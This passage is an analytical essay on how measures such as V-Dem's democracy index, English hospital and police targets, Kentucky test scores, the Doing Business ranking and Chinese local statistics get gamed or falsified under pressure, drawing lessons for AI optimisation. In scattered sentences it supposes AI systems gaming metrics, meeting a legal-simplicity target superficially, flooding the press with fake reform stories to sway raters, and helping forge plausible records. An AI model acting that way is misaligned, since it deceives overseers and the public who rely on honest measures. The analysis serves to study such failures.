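| How countries are weighted | Fall in the Liberal Democracy Index from its peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
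| Equally | 10% since 2012 | Same as in 1995 |
| By population | 30% since 2003 | Same as in 1978 |
| By GDP | Over 36% since 2000 | Lowest in over 50 years |

In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators argue that some of the report's conclusions are overstated. They prefer to weight countries equally, which gives a world average of 0.374 in 2024 and 0.372 in 2025. The index did not change by a statistically significant amount in 175 of 179 countries. The main exception was the United States, which fell from 0.75 to 0.57. According to V-Dem, only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 showed a larger drop.

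The commentary also partly reconciles the two sides. In countries that still hold regular elections, V-Dem's own measure of clean elections has been flat on average over the past decade. The decline began with freedom of expression and association, and more recently coups have added to it. Little and Meng mostly measured elections, so it isn't surprising that they found stability.

### Ranking countries and detecting change

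V-Dem's index is good enough for rough ranking. Coppedge and colleagues report that it correlates at 0.85 with the Polity score and 0.90 with Freedom House's rating of political rights, both older measures. These correlations may overstate the accuracy of all three, since the people who produce the ratings could share the same blind spots, but there is little reason to doubt that Denmark is more democratic than Belarus.

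Changes from year to year are harder to measure, especially if they are as small as the effects of most policies. A country that scores 1 for elected officials and suffrage and 0.8 for each of the other three components has an Electoral Democracy Index of 0.68. Suppose its government starts funding independent local newspapers, and this raises freedom of expression from 0.80 to 0.85. The weighted sum rises from 0.85 to 0.8625 and the product from 0.512 to 0.544, so the index rises by about 0.022.

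V-Dem's interval for the United States on this index in 2025 ran from 0.69 to 0.79. If our country's interval is equally wide, the policy's effect is less than a quarter of that width. V-Dem is confident that a change is more than measurement error when the intervals before and after it do not overlap, which here would require a rise of more than 0.10. Nord and colleagues treat changes of less than 0.05 on this index as noise.

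If the errors in the two years were independent and normally distributed, the measured score would go up after this successful policy only about 62 per cent of the time. A randomised trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect would need roughly 160 countries with the policy and 160 without, and V-Dem covers only 179. The real odds are probably somewhat better, because mostly the same experts rate both years and their errors carry over from one to the next. Even so, an AI system that tried many policies with effects of this size and kept whichever was followed by the biggest rise would be choosing mostly on the basis of measurement error.

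Scores can also change, or fail to change, for reasons unrelated to the country. V-Dem's *Cautionary Notes* warn that when fewer than five experts answer a question, the estimate sometimes changes significantly, most likely because of which experts have dropped out. V-Dem rescores its questions about the conduct of elections only in election years. The American election scores for 2025 therefore describe the 2024 elections, and would not reflect a reform that has improved or damaged election administration since then.

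### Staying valid under pressure

None of this evidence shows what would happen if governments, or AI systems working for them, tried to raise the index. The correlations come from decades in which most governments had little to gain from a better score, so both an easily gamed index and a hard-to-game one could have produced them. Sensitivity to change doesn't show that an index is hard to game either, because a measure that responds promptly to real reforms can respond just as promptly to fake ones.

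Objective indicators protect a measure from experts' changing moods, but a government can also see exactly what it has to do to score well. For example, Little and Meng's index gives countries credit for having term limits in the constitution, which anyone can check. Their data also include 34 cases in which a leader evaded the limit and stayed in office. If foreign aid depended on this index, a government could adopt a term limit and plan to evade it later. It could also license a compliant opposition party to look more competitive.

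Experts are harder to fool with a reform that exists only on paper, but people can try to influence the experts instead. V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret partly because its data can affect a country's standing, which gives some governments a reason to try to change their ratings. Secrecy makes the experts harder to bribe or threaten. V-Dem also looks for experts whose ratings jump suddenly or differ implausibly from their colleagues'. In ten years, it has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen of about 5,000 experts.

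These checks look for individual experts who stand out. They would probably miss a government that changed what all of its country's experts read and heard, for instance by using AI to fill the local press with convincing stories of reform. The experts' ratings would then shift together, which Knutsen and colleagues say their model can't correct. Little and Meng worry that news coverage may unintentionally make experts too harsh, and a government could use the same mechanism to make them too lenient.

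### Whether any weighting can be neutral

Even if every component were measured perfectly, people could still disagree about what democracy is. Coppedge and colleagues see no consensus on what it means "beyond a vague notion of rule by the people". They identify seven principles of democracy and publish full indices for five. They could not find a defensible way to measure the other two, majority rule and consensus, which conflict with each other on most institutional questions. Philosophers call a concept *essentially contested* when people who fully understand it will still disagree about what it requires. If democracy is such a concept, any single score reflects one side of a political argument, and a system that optimises the score imposes that side on everyone else.

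Coppedge and colleagues tried several other formulas, including a pure sum and a pure product, and the results correlated with the official index at between 0.94 and 0.99. They explain that the results are so similar because most of the components are strongly correlated with one another. Someone trying to raise the score can break that pattern, and the choice of weights could then matter more.

Suppose a country scores 1 for elected officials, suffrage and association, 0.8 for clean elections and 0.5 for freedom of expression. The government then perfects its election administration, raising clean elections to 1, but new press restrictions lower freedom of expression to 0.35. The weighted sum rises from 0.825 to 0.8375, but the product falls from 0.40 to 0.35. The government has made its country more democratic by one formula and less by the other, although the two rank existing countries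 in nearly the same order. V-Dem can leave the choice of formula open by publishing the components separately for researchers to combine as they like. An AI system choosing between policies needs a single ordering, so somebody has to pick the weights.

A more modest view is that partial measures are enough if people use them only as minimum standards or alarms. People who disagree about the ideal democracy may still agree that a country is in trouble when it cancels its elections or jails its journalists. Large changes are also much easier to detect, and the American drop of 0.18 was well outside the usual noise. But it is hard to choose what to watch. The American scores for suffrage, elected officials and clean elections did not change in 2025, so an alarm based only on those would have missed the largest one-year fall in the country's history. Little and Meng's index of party choice has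 a similar weakness, because its average is about 0.95 and most countries can't be told apart by their scores.

Others hope better data will resolve the disagreement. *Towards a unified approach to research on democratic backsliding*, a review of more than 100 papers, attributes much of it to researchers paying too little attention to how they measure democracy and which concept of it they use. Democratic Erosion (2025), a project that catalogues events such as attacks on courts, recommends matching the data to the question, since events show what is happening within a country but are hard to add up across countries. Little and Meng suggest asking experts for more facts, such as the percentage of the media owned by the state.

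Such improvements would help most with detecting change. Doubling the number of experts would reduce the error from their independent mistakes by about 30 per cent, but not the error from mistakes they share. Even with better data, researchers would still have to choose the weights, and they couldn't tell how an index would behave under optimisation pressure from data collected without it. For now, there is a much stronger case for using these scores to warn of decline than for optimising them.

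### Measures of human influence

The metrics that Kulveit and colleagues proposed for detecting gradual disempowerment must meet the same demands, with far less research behind them. The complexity of legislation, for instance, probably wouldn't rank countries sensibly, even roughly. A dictator's decree can be short and clear, while a democracy's tax code may run to thousands of pages because many groups had enough influence to win exceptions.

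Legal complexity might work better for following one country over time. Researchers would have to learn how much it varies for ordinary reasons, such as a big tax reform or a new drafting style, before they could treat a rise as a warning. If a parliament set a target for simplicity, an AI drafting tool could meet it by writing shorter sentences and moving the difficult details into regulations or software that the metric doesn't cover. That would make the laws easier to read without helping citizens understand how the state was treating them.

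Weighting would be contentious here too. Many democracies deliberately limit voters' influence over interest rates, so less popular influence over a decision is not always a loss. Anyone building an overall index of human influence would have to judge which decisions people ought to control, and how directly.

V-Dem's method might be a better starting point than counting words. Several experts in each country could estimate how often ministers reject or substantially change advice from AI systems, and vignettes about invented ministries would show whether the experts were using the scale in the same way. But the experts could judge only from what they saw. If ministers sincerely adopted whatever their AI systems recommended and defended it in public as their own view, the experts might all overestimate human influence. Because they agreed, V-Dem's statistical model would produce a narrow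 uncertainty interval around the wrong estimate.

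## Records of government targets in hospitals, schools, police forces and country rankings

Governments have attached rewards and penalties to indicators for decades, but the results are often hard to interpret. If waiting times fall after a minister starts sacking managers over them, the hospitals may have improved or the records may have become less accurate. The most useful cases have a *held-out measure*, a second measure of the same goal that carries no reward or penalty. In the cases below, this was usually a survey, a death register or a test that nobody had a reason to prepare for.

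### Waiting times in English hospitals

Between 2001 and 2005, every NHS trust in England (a local body running hospitals, ambulances or other services) received a public rating of zero to three stars (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, mostly for waiting times, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs.

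The official figures improved. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had officially waited over a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of people on the waiting list, respectively, had waited that long.

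Bevan and Hood also found a lot of gaming and falsification. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, which left a suspicious spike just below the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and classified them as beds. In the worst case, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort toward measured work.

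In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients said so in a survey. The survey figure had still risen from 69 per cent two years earlier. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported progress was genuine, because nobody had audited the data systematically. They raised the possibility that the government preferred not to check, which resembles Goodhart's second mechanism.

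*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waits for planned treatment changed in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004. The two countries had a common health policy until 1999, and only England then adopted the strict targets. The study used records of individual patients instead of the published waiting lists. Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the wait at the 90th percentile fell by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day. An earlier paper by the same team, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), found that English waits fell relative to Scottish ones whichever data they used, though the size of the effect varied.

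The estimates imply that about two-thirds of the 13 days came from waits getting longer in Scotland, and a third from waits getting shorter in England. The result therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would probably have lengthened too without the targets. Propper and colleagues think this is plausible, because waits followed a similar path in Wales and Northern Ireland.

Propper and colleagues found little sign that the improvement harmed other patients. Planned admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland, and emergency admissions did not fall. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from a base of about 1.7 per cent. This is weak evidence that the targets reduced deaths, because English hospitals under more pressure from the targets had no fewer deaths than others, but deaths do not seem to have risen. Hospitals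 did manipulate their waiting lists. When the share of patients about to breach the target rose by one percentage point, a hospital suspended about 2 per cent more patients from its list and removed over 2 per cent more. The researchers could not follow what happened to patients who were removed and never treated.

Their data, like the target, also measure waits from when a doctor decides to admit the patient, so neither counts time spent waiting for that decision. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues that examined this uncounted time for 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell drastically, but the total time patients waited in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before joining the list. The study covers a slightly later period, so it doesn't overturn the comparison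 with Scotland, but it makes the 13 days a less reliable measure of what patients gained.

### The four-hour emergency target

The best evidence that a heavily gamed target can still do good comes from English emergency departments. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, which the government later relaxed to 95 per cent. By 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, while it received an average of $140 for treating a patient.

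Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits between 2011 and 2013. A graph of how long patients stayed has a huge spike just before four hours. The target applied everywhere in England, so they had no unaffected group to compare with. Instead, they fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the graph that the target was unlikely to affect, and used it to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target.

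They then compared patients' outcomes with those this curve predicted. The target cut time in the department by 19 minutes for the patients it affected. It also distorted doctors' decisions, raising admissions among these patients by 12 per cent. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been placeholders, because the patients received little further treatment. Costs rose by about 5 per cent, but deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent, or 0.4 percentage points. In the final version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), the time saved is 21 minutes and the fall in deaths is again 14 per cent.

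The data on deaths come from the national death register, which hospitals cannot alter to meet a waiting target. The main weakness is the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were otherwise similar to those who stayed beyond four hours. If staff had hurried healthier patients, the target would appear to save lives even if it didn't. Gruber and colleagues checked this using age, sex and arrival by ambulance, and found only a small difference in sex. They could not check what doctors saw at the bedside. But deaths fell most for the most serious diagnoses, where the target shortened waits most. The fall also did not depend on how much the target increased admissions. This suggests that faster treatment saved the lives.

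Bevan and Hood had treated a similar, smaller peak at four hours as a sign of gaming. They may well have been right, but the later study shows that such a peak doesn't prove a Goodhart failure.

### Test scores in Kentucky and Chicago

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a new state test, KIRIS, and used the results to decide which schools received cash rewards and which faced state supervision. Scores rose quickly, but Harp (1995) reported that an expert panel had judged the test too unreliable to be used this way.

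Koretz and Barron (1998), in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, asked whether pupils had really learned more. They compared KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by only a sample of pupils, with no consequences for their schools. Kentucky had designed KIRIS to measure similar skills, so real progress should have appeared on both tests. Between 1992 and 1994, reading scores for nine- and ten-year-olds rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS, enough to move an average pupil past roughly a quarter of the others. Kentucky's NAEP reading score was 213 in 1992, according to NAEP's *2013 State Snapshot Report* (2013), and about 212 in 1994. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but about four times as much on KIRIS.

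Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge. Teachers can raise scores this way without cheating, because they only have to predict which small part of a subject the test will cover. Koretz later argued in Education Week (2008) that matching a test closely to the curriculum doesn't solve the problem, because scores can still be inflated when teachers drop other important material.

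Gains on the low-stakes test, NAEP, could also be misleading. Kentucky's reading score rose to 217.5 in 1998, but an analysis by Lauress Wise noted that the share of pupils excluded from the test because of disabilities or limited English had also risen, from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent. Those pupils would probably have scored below average, so excluding more of them could raise the state's score.

Kentucky seems to have been an extreme case. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP across the United States from 2009 to 2024, using 750 two-year changes in state scores. On average, the state tests showed 0.05 standard deviations more progress every two years than NAEP did, though part of the gap may reflect differences in what the tests cover. State scores exaggerated progress but still gave a good idea of where pupils were improving, because the two sets of changes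 had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 after correcting for measurement error. NAEP's small samples make its two-year changes noisy, and reardon and colleagues find that combining both tests can estimate progress better than using NAEP alone.

Some teachers did cheat. In *Rotten Apples*, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) searched Chicago's test records from 1993 to 2000 for two signs of it. The first was a class whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, since real learning should mostly last. The second was a strange pattern in the answers, such as a run of identical answers from many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign alone could be innocent, but in classes that showed both, an adult had probably changed the answer sheets. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and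 that it became more common when the stakes rose.

In 2002 the Chicago school system retested about 120 classes a few weeks after the main test, with its own officials handling the answer sheets. The results provided a check on the method for detecting cheating. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a grade level on average. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept nearly all of those gains, so the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching.

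### Recorded crime in England and Wales

Police forces in England and Wales worked for years under targets to reduce recorded crime and to solve more of it. The police decide what to record, so a force could lower its figures without reducing crime by treating a report as a misunderstanding or by choosing a less serious category.

The held-out measure was the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks tens of thousands of people each year whether they have been victims of crime, reported or not. In 2013 the Office for National Statistics compared similar offences in the survey and in police records, and found that recorded crime had been falling about twice as fast as the survey suggested since 2006/07. Serving and former officers then told a parliamentary committee that forces were manipulating the figures. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority stopped designating police recorded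 crime as "National Statistics", a label for official statistics that meet its quality standards.

Later that year, the police inspectorate compared thousands of reports from the public with what forces had recorded. It estimated that forces had failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year, including about a quarter of reported sexual offences. Inspectors blamed poor supervision and training as well as pressure to meet targets, so the 19 per cent does not measure gaming alone. Crime probably did fall during these years, since the survey also shows a decline. But the under-recording harmed victims whose cases the police never investigated, and it misled anyone using the figures to compare forces.

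### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

From 2003 the World Bank scored countries each year on how easy their rules made it to run a business. Local lawyers and other experts estimated, for instance, how many days a standard firm would need to get a construction permit. The Bank attached no formal reward to the ranking, but investors and the press paid attention, and many governments set up teams to improve their rank. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The ranking covered only the two main business cities in very large countries (Delhi and Mumbai in India), so reforms there could raise the country's rank even if nothing changed elsewhere.

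The Bank also ran separate surveys asking firms how long such procedures had actually taken. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the two in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015) and found that the official requirements were a poor guide to firms' experience. Where enforcement was weak, firms tended to negotiate their own arrangements with officials. A government could therefore improve its score by shortening a procedure that few firms followed.

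The World Bank discontinued the ranking in September 2021 because its own staff had falsified data. A law firm that the Bank had hired to investigate reported the same day that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders, who were seeking China's support for an increase in the Bank's capital. The changes moved China from 85th to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the changes, disputed the findings. Chinese officials have also falsified statistics within China, but in this case the organisation that produced the measure had its own reason to change it.

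### Why some targets did more good than others

The four-hour target closely matched its goal, because emergency patients benefit directly from being treated sooner. Even a manager who cared only about the fine had to get them seen. Kentucky's test and Doing Business matched their goals less closely, since the test covered a sample of what pupils should know and Doing Business covered rules that firms often ignored.

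British water regulation provides a recent example of a measure that is distant from its goal. In March 2026 the government celebrated a 35 per cent fall in sewage spills per storm overflow during the previous year. Leek (2026) points out in *There's No Such Thing as Society in the Objective Function* that this figure counts spills without measuring whether rivers are clean, and that it changes with the rain. A dry year would improve it even if no company repaired anything. Leek also classified the primary legal duties of Britain's regulators and found that only 2 of 18 in the original laws concerned the environment, safety or vulnerable customers. Amendments have raised this to 6 of 21. This suggests that regulators' formal objectives left out much of what the public wanted, though the classification is one analyst's judgement and doesn't show that the wording of the duties caused the pollution.

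A target can be close to the real goal and still be gamed. Reaching a dying patient within eight minutes is about as close to the goal as a public target can get, yet a third of ambulance trusts altered their times. Changing a time in a database takes almost no effort, whereas a faster response needs another vehicle and crew. Altering records seems to have been harder or riskier in emergency departments by 2011. Gruber and colleagues note that nearly a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points and were heavily penalised, when a little recoding would have spared them. AI could make altering records easier and less risky by helping to produce plausible ones.

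A second measure doesn't prevent gaming either. The crime survey had existed since the 1980s, but it was too small to show which police forces were under-recording crime, and the practice went on for years. The World Bank had evidence from its own surveys six years before it dropped the ranking. In both cases the second measure helped only once somebody with authority acted on it. Chicago's retest worked faster because it could identify individual classrooms, so the school system could discipline the teachers.

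It is hard to say how often targets fail, because researchers can only see that a measure has separated from its goal where someone has collected other evidence about the goal. The harm to the eye patients became known because staff had filled in an incident form for every patient. Without those forms, the hospital's figures would have shown only that it was seeing new patients sooner.

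## China's cadre evaluation and the falsification of local statistics

*Cadre evaluation* is the Chinese system that scores officials (cadres) on numerical targets and ties promotion to the scores. It covers officials down to the level of some 3,000 counties and districts. County leaders control the office that calculates the growth figure their careers depend on, which has given them a more direct way to falsify results than the English ambulance trusts had when they altered their own records of response times. Outside researchers and the central government have both spent years trying to work out how much of what the counties and districts report is true.

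### How the system works

Each level of government sets targets for the level below, which divides them up and passes them on. Officials often raise the targets along the way, presumably because a city that asks its counties for more than it needs can still meet its own target if some fall short. A province that wants 6 per cent growth might ask its cities for 7, which might then ask their counties for 8. Superiors then rank their subordinates and circulate the results. State companies use the same methods. Xinhua's *公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (2026), a notice of three disciplinary cases from November, describes how the Heilongjiang branch of China Post set excessive growth targets, raised them at each level, and ranked its offices every month and sometimes every day.

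Economic growth has been the most important measure in cadre evaluation. A county has two leaders, a party secretary in charge of personnel and a magistrate in charge of the economy, and their superiors judge both heavily on GDP growth. No published rule links growth to promotion, but *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian, 2023) cites several studies which find that leaders who report faster growth are more likely to be promoted.

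The county statistics bureau calculates the county's GDP, and the two leaders control the bureau's staffing and budget. They can ask it to make up a number. They can also collect extra "tax" from firms and return it later, double-count the subsidiaries that local firms own elsewhere, or tell firms to overstate their income.

Nian models this as a contest between two leaders, who each divide limited effort between raising growth and inventing it. Their superiors see only the total, plus some luck, so a point of invented growth helps a leader as much as a point of real growth. If both kinds take the same effort, and that effort rises with the square of the amount, a leader who uses all their effort will produce equal amounts, say five points of each. If inspectors then have an even chance of catching the invented growth, and superiors subtract whatever the inspectors catch, the leader does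 best with about 6.3 points of real growth and 3.2 points of invented growth. Reported growth falls from 10 per cent to 9.5 even though real growth has risen, so the inspections would look harmful to anyone who judged them by the reported figure.

The central government knows about the problem but has few other ways to judge its officials. Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats*, argues that leaders rely on statistics because they lack the resources to audit every locality. In a democracy, voters have some idea of how the economy is doing and can punish a government whose figures don't match their experience. China has no competitive elections for its leaders and little press freedom, so false figures are less likely to be exposed.

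### GDP and electricity

According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007 that Wallace quotes, Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, called GDP figures "man-made" and said they were for reference only. He followed Liaoning province's economy through electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending instead. He thought the freight and lending figures were fairly accurate because railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so someone has to pay for every tonne or loan recorded.

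Wallace used electricity in a similar way, as a held-out measure of growth. GDP makes headlines and affects careers, while few people pay attention to electricity figures. If officials inflate GDP for political reasons, the gap between GDP growth and electricity growth should widen when the political stakes are highest. Wallace found this pattern in China's provinces, where the gap was larger in years when the leadership changed. Outgoing leaders may have inflated GDP to win a promotion, or new ones to show a strong start.

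Electricity and GDP can also diverge without manipulation. In early 2009, during the global financial crisis, China's electricity production was about 10 per cent lower than a year earlier, yet official GDP growth had only dipped to 6.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2008. Wallace thinks this looks like manipulation, but a slump concentrated in steel and other industries that use a lot of power could have produced some of the gap. The provincial result is more convincing because ordinary errors would not be expected to follow the political calendar. It is still indirect evidence, since new leaders might change what a province produces as well as what it reports, and Wallace describes it only as consistent with manipulation.

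Checking reported growth against electricity use also depends on officials having no reason to falsify the electricity figures. Once they learn that their superiors make this check, they have a reason to inflate both figures.

### Inspectors from outside the county

In 2005 the National Bureau of Statistics placed survey teams in 40 per cent of counties to collect data such as consumer prices and grain output. A reform in 2009 also had these teams check the local government's statistics. The Bureau appointed and paid the team members, who could report directly to it. Penalties ranged from a warning to dismissal and applied even to leaders who had only failed to notice severe distortion, which made it harder to blame everything on the statisticians.

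Nian compared counties with and without these teams from 2005 to 2018, measuring manipulation as the gap between a county's reported GDP growth and the growth in its satellite-recorded night-time light. After the reform, the gap fell by 0.58 percentage points in counties with survey teams relative to the others, equal to 5.3 per cent of average reported growth.

The comparison is unusually strong for this subject. The two groups of counties followed the same trend before 2009, including during the four years when the teams were present but had no policing role. Most of the teams also grew out of rural survey teams that the government had set up in randomly chosen counties in 1984. When Nian used only that random selection, the results were similar.

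The 0.58 points measure the difference that independent inspectors made, not all the growth that officials invented. The reform applied everywhere, and leaders in counties without a team still had to contend with their own statistics bureau, although it depended on them for money and jobs. Leaders in counties with a team may also have kept exaggerating on a smaller scale.

The reform seems to have worked by deterring leaders from cheating. It didn't change who held office, and the effect was much the same when Nian looked only at how individual leaders behaved before and after it. The effect was weaker in places with poor institutions, where inspectors may have colluded with the people they were checking. It was also weaker among leaders who had more to gain from promotion, which is discouraging because they presumably had the strongest motive to cheat.

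The effects went beyond more accurate figures. County governments' annual reports put more emphasis on attracting business and on market reform, as the model predicts if leaders switch from faking growth figures to pursuing growth. Bank lending and the number of new firms rose. In household surveys, people reported more trust in local officials and rated their government's performance higher. Their trust in people generally did not change, so general optimism is an unlikely explanation. Trust in officials rose as they became more honest about growth, even though corruption apparently did not change.

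### Air monitors that officials could not edit

In October 2011 the American embassy's air monitor in Beijing gave a reading above the top of its index, while the city officially described the air as "slightly polluted". This difference could have arisen without anyone falsifying data. Wallace notes that the official figures measured particles of a different size, and that the government had moved its monitoring sites towards suburbs with cleaner air.

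Other cities do seem to have falsified their readings. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied what happened when the central government automated air monitoring, so that local officials no longer handled the data on its way to Beijing. They compared each city's readings of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after the change. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 per cent and stayed up. The switch would not have made the air dirtier, so the jump is a good measure of earlier under-reporting. It implies that officials had been leaving out about a quarter of the pollution (35 parts in 135). Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that the false figures had left people less protected than they would have chosen to be.

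Officials who could no longer edit the pollution readings still had to improve them. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng (2024) found that these officials began to enforce pollution rules more strictly against firms near the monitors. Officials with strong career incentives drove most of the change, which was larger where officials had less scope to manipulate the data. Enforcement also became better targeted, and overall pollution fell.

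This is a much better outcome than falsification, but it isn't quite what the central government wanted. A factory near a monitor raises the official reading more than a similar factory thirty kilometres away, but it doesn't necessarily harm more people. Favouring the monitored area is gaming to the extent that officials neglect pollution elsewhere. The automatic monitors had made the dishonest methods harder, so the easiest remaining way to improve the number was to clean some of the air. Much of the officials' effort therefore served the goal, although the monitors hadn't made them care about pollution for its own sake.

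### The campaign of 2026

None of this ended the practice. In 2018, nine years after the statistics reform, the National Bureau of Statistics named cities in five provincial-level areas that had helped about 200 firms report "seriously exaggerated" figures. According to Caixin Global's *Five Regions Caught Telling Companies to Cook Their Books* (2018), staff at local statistics bureaus told firms what to invent and sometimes filled in the false figures themselves.

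The Communist Party made the problem a national priority in 2026. From late February to July, it ran a study campaign for all its members on "a correct understanding of what it means to perform well", as Xinhua's *Sacrificing environment for economic growth, official draws scrutiny* (2026) translates the phrase. Wei's *Just how far are China's local officials going* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, calls it the "correct view of political performance". Under this principle, superiors should judge officials by improvements in people's lives and by lasting results, even if those results are not immediately visible. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because superiors would have to reward results they can't yet see.

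The Party's disciplinary commission published a series of cases as warnings to officials. In one, from 15 June, it accused a former Party chief of Jinxi County, in Jiangxi province, of bringing heavily polluting chemical plants into an industrial park for quick growth and pressing environmental officials to be lenient with them. The case involved no false statistics. The plants' output was presumably real, but the growth target did not account for their pollution.

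The 28 June cases mostly involved false accounts. Xinhua's *公开通报3起政绩观偏差问题* (2026), which carries the official notice, describes how the southern city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. Nanning had earlier given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. Officials changed the price on the old documents from zero to between 840,000 and 500 million yuan, and the companies paid. The city recorded the money as revenue, then returned it as "compensation" for land, so the companies could pay it again. One plot went through this cycle 18 times.

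According to the same notice, Xiaoshan district in Hangzhou falsely told its superiors that two of its financing companies had cleared their hidden debts (borrowing that a local government keeps off its books). Jiuquan, in the north-west, obtained 55.95 million yuan of central funds by presenting a park's water features as flood control and pollution treatment. The park's finished islands and viewing platforms obstructed floodwater drainage.

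The National Audit Office found that 21 provinces and municipalities had inflated their revenue in 2025 by a combined 60 billion yuan, according to the consultancy Trivium China's *Cooking the books* (2026). They used much the same method as Nanning, sending money to public bodies and state companies and taking it back as revenue. Officials have an incentive to do this because revenue growth and the ratio of debt to revenue both count towards their evaluations, and because counties and townships often have to meet a revenue target before they receive subsidies.

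Sixty billion yuan is not a huge sum nationally. The central government's own budget revenue in 2025 was roughly 160 times as much, at about 9.7 trillion yuan, according to CCTV News' *2025年度审计工作报告发布 中央财政赤字与预算持平* (2026). But the sum includes only what auditors found. They also caught 17 counties exaggerating the expected income of infrastructure projects so that they could issue bonds for them. Trivium China thinks the true number is probably much higher, because the auditors are unlikely to have examined all 3,000 or so counties and districts. Six per cent of the financing companies the auditors surveyed had got off an official list of indebted firms without really clearing their debts, in some cases by deleting the records.

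Trivium China also notes that auditors had reported the same practices in each of the past few years. By April 2026, according to CCTV News, authorities had disciplined or otherwise dealt with more than 3,690 people over the previous year's audit findings, which covered many kinds of misconduct besides false figures. Trivium China says the practices persisted because local officials still faced the same fiscal pressures and career incentives.

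### When the correction is for show

In October 2025 a separate drive against "formalism", the Party's term for going through the motions, made statistical fraud one of its six main concerns. In July 2026 its organisers reported on how two Fujian cities, Zhangzhou and Nanping, had responded. According to Xinhua's *公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (2026), some of their counties and districts were still interfering with firms' figures in 2025. Some officials delivered "guidance figures" to individual recipients in envelopes. Others forged approval papers for projects that did not exist, or filled in firms' returns themselves, as statistics staff had done in 2018.

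The National Bureau of Statistics had told the two cities about fraud in three of their counties and districts, but in the first half of 2026 the cities still rated all three as excellent for their performance the previous year. Zhangzhou's Changtai district kept misreporting even after the national drive had begun, and its industrial output figures for January to May 2026 had a misreporting rate of 28.28 per cent. Officials had told some half-closed factories to report at least as much output as a year earlier.

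Ten days later the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, published a commentary on the case. In *人民锐评：严查假数字背后的“假整改”*, Zhang (2026) complained that the two cities were using formalism to correct formalism. After their superiors issued documents and named offenders, the cities only pretended to comply, which taught officials that they could carry on as before once they got through the inspection. Zhang mostly blamed officials' character and loyalty, but also wrote that rigid evaluation that gave too much weight to totals and growth rates had pushed local officials to fill the gap with made-up data.

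A city might be reluctant to correct its districts' figures. Zhangzhou has its own targets, and Changtai's output counts towards the city's total, so correcting the district's figures would have lowered the city's too. Goodhart described the same reluctance in authorities that set targets. Under cadre evaluation, it can occur at every level except the top, because nearly all the officials who check figures also have to report their own.

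The central government also has an interest in looking good, and it chooses which cases to publish. Its notices are detailed and often embarrassing to the officials involved, so they are good evidence of how falsification works, but not of whether it is growing, since an increase in notices may only reflect more inspections.

### Checking a target or dropping it

Two of the places named earlier in 2026 tried different remedies. In April, the authorities had reported that Nanjing rewarded its districts for foreign trade without checking the data, and that at least one district had "bought" export figures from elsewhere to improve its rank. If the exports were real, buying the figures would have left the national total unchanged but overstated Nanjing's trade.

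Nanjing kept the target but began to verify the figures reported for it. Ling and Shen (2026) report for Xinhua, in *江苏南京：深入整治外贸乱象 树牢正确政绩观*, that the city used to accept firms' customs declarations without checking them. It now compares them with information from the tax, social insurance and market regulators. On 11 May the tax office reported that one trading company's tax payments looked abnormal. On 29 May the city confirmed the problem, and it removed 85.12 million yuan of trade from its statistics. It also stopped circulating frequent rankings and added new indicators, including one for developing trading firms. A district could presumably game this indicator by registering firms that do little trade.

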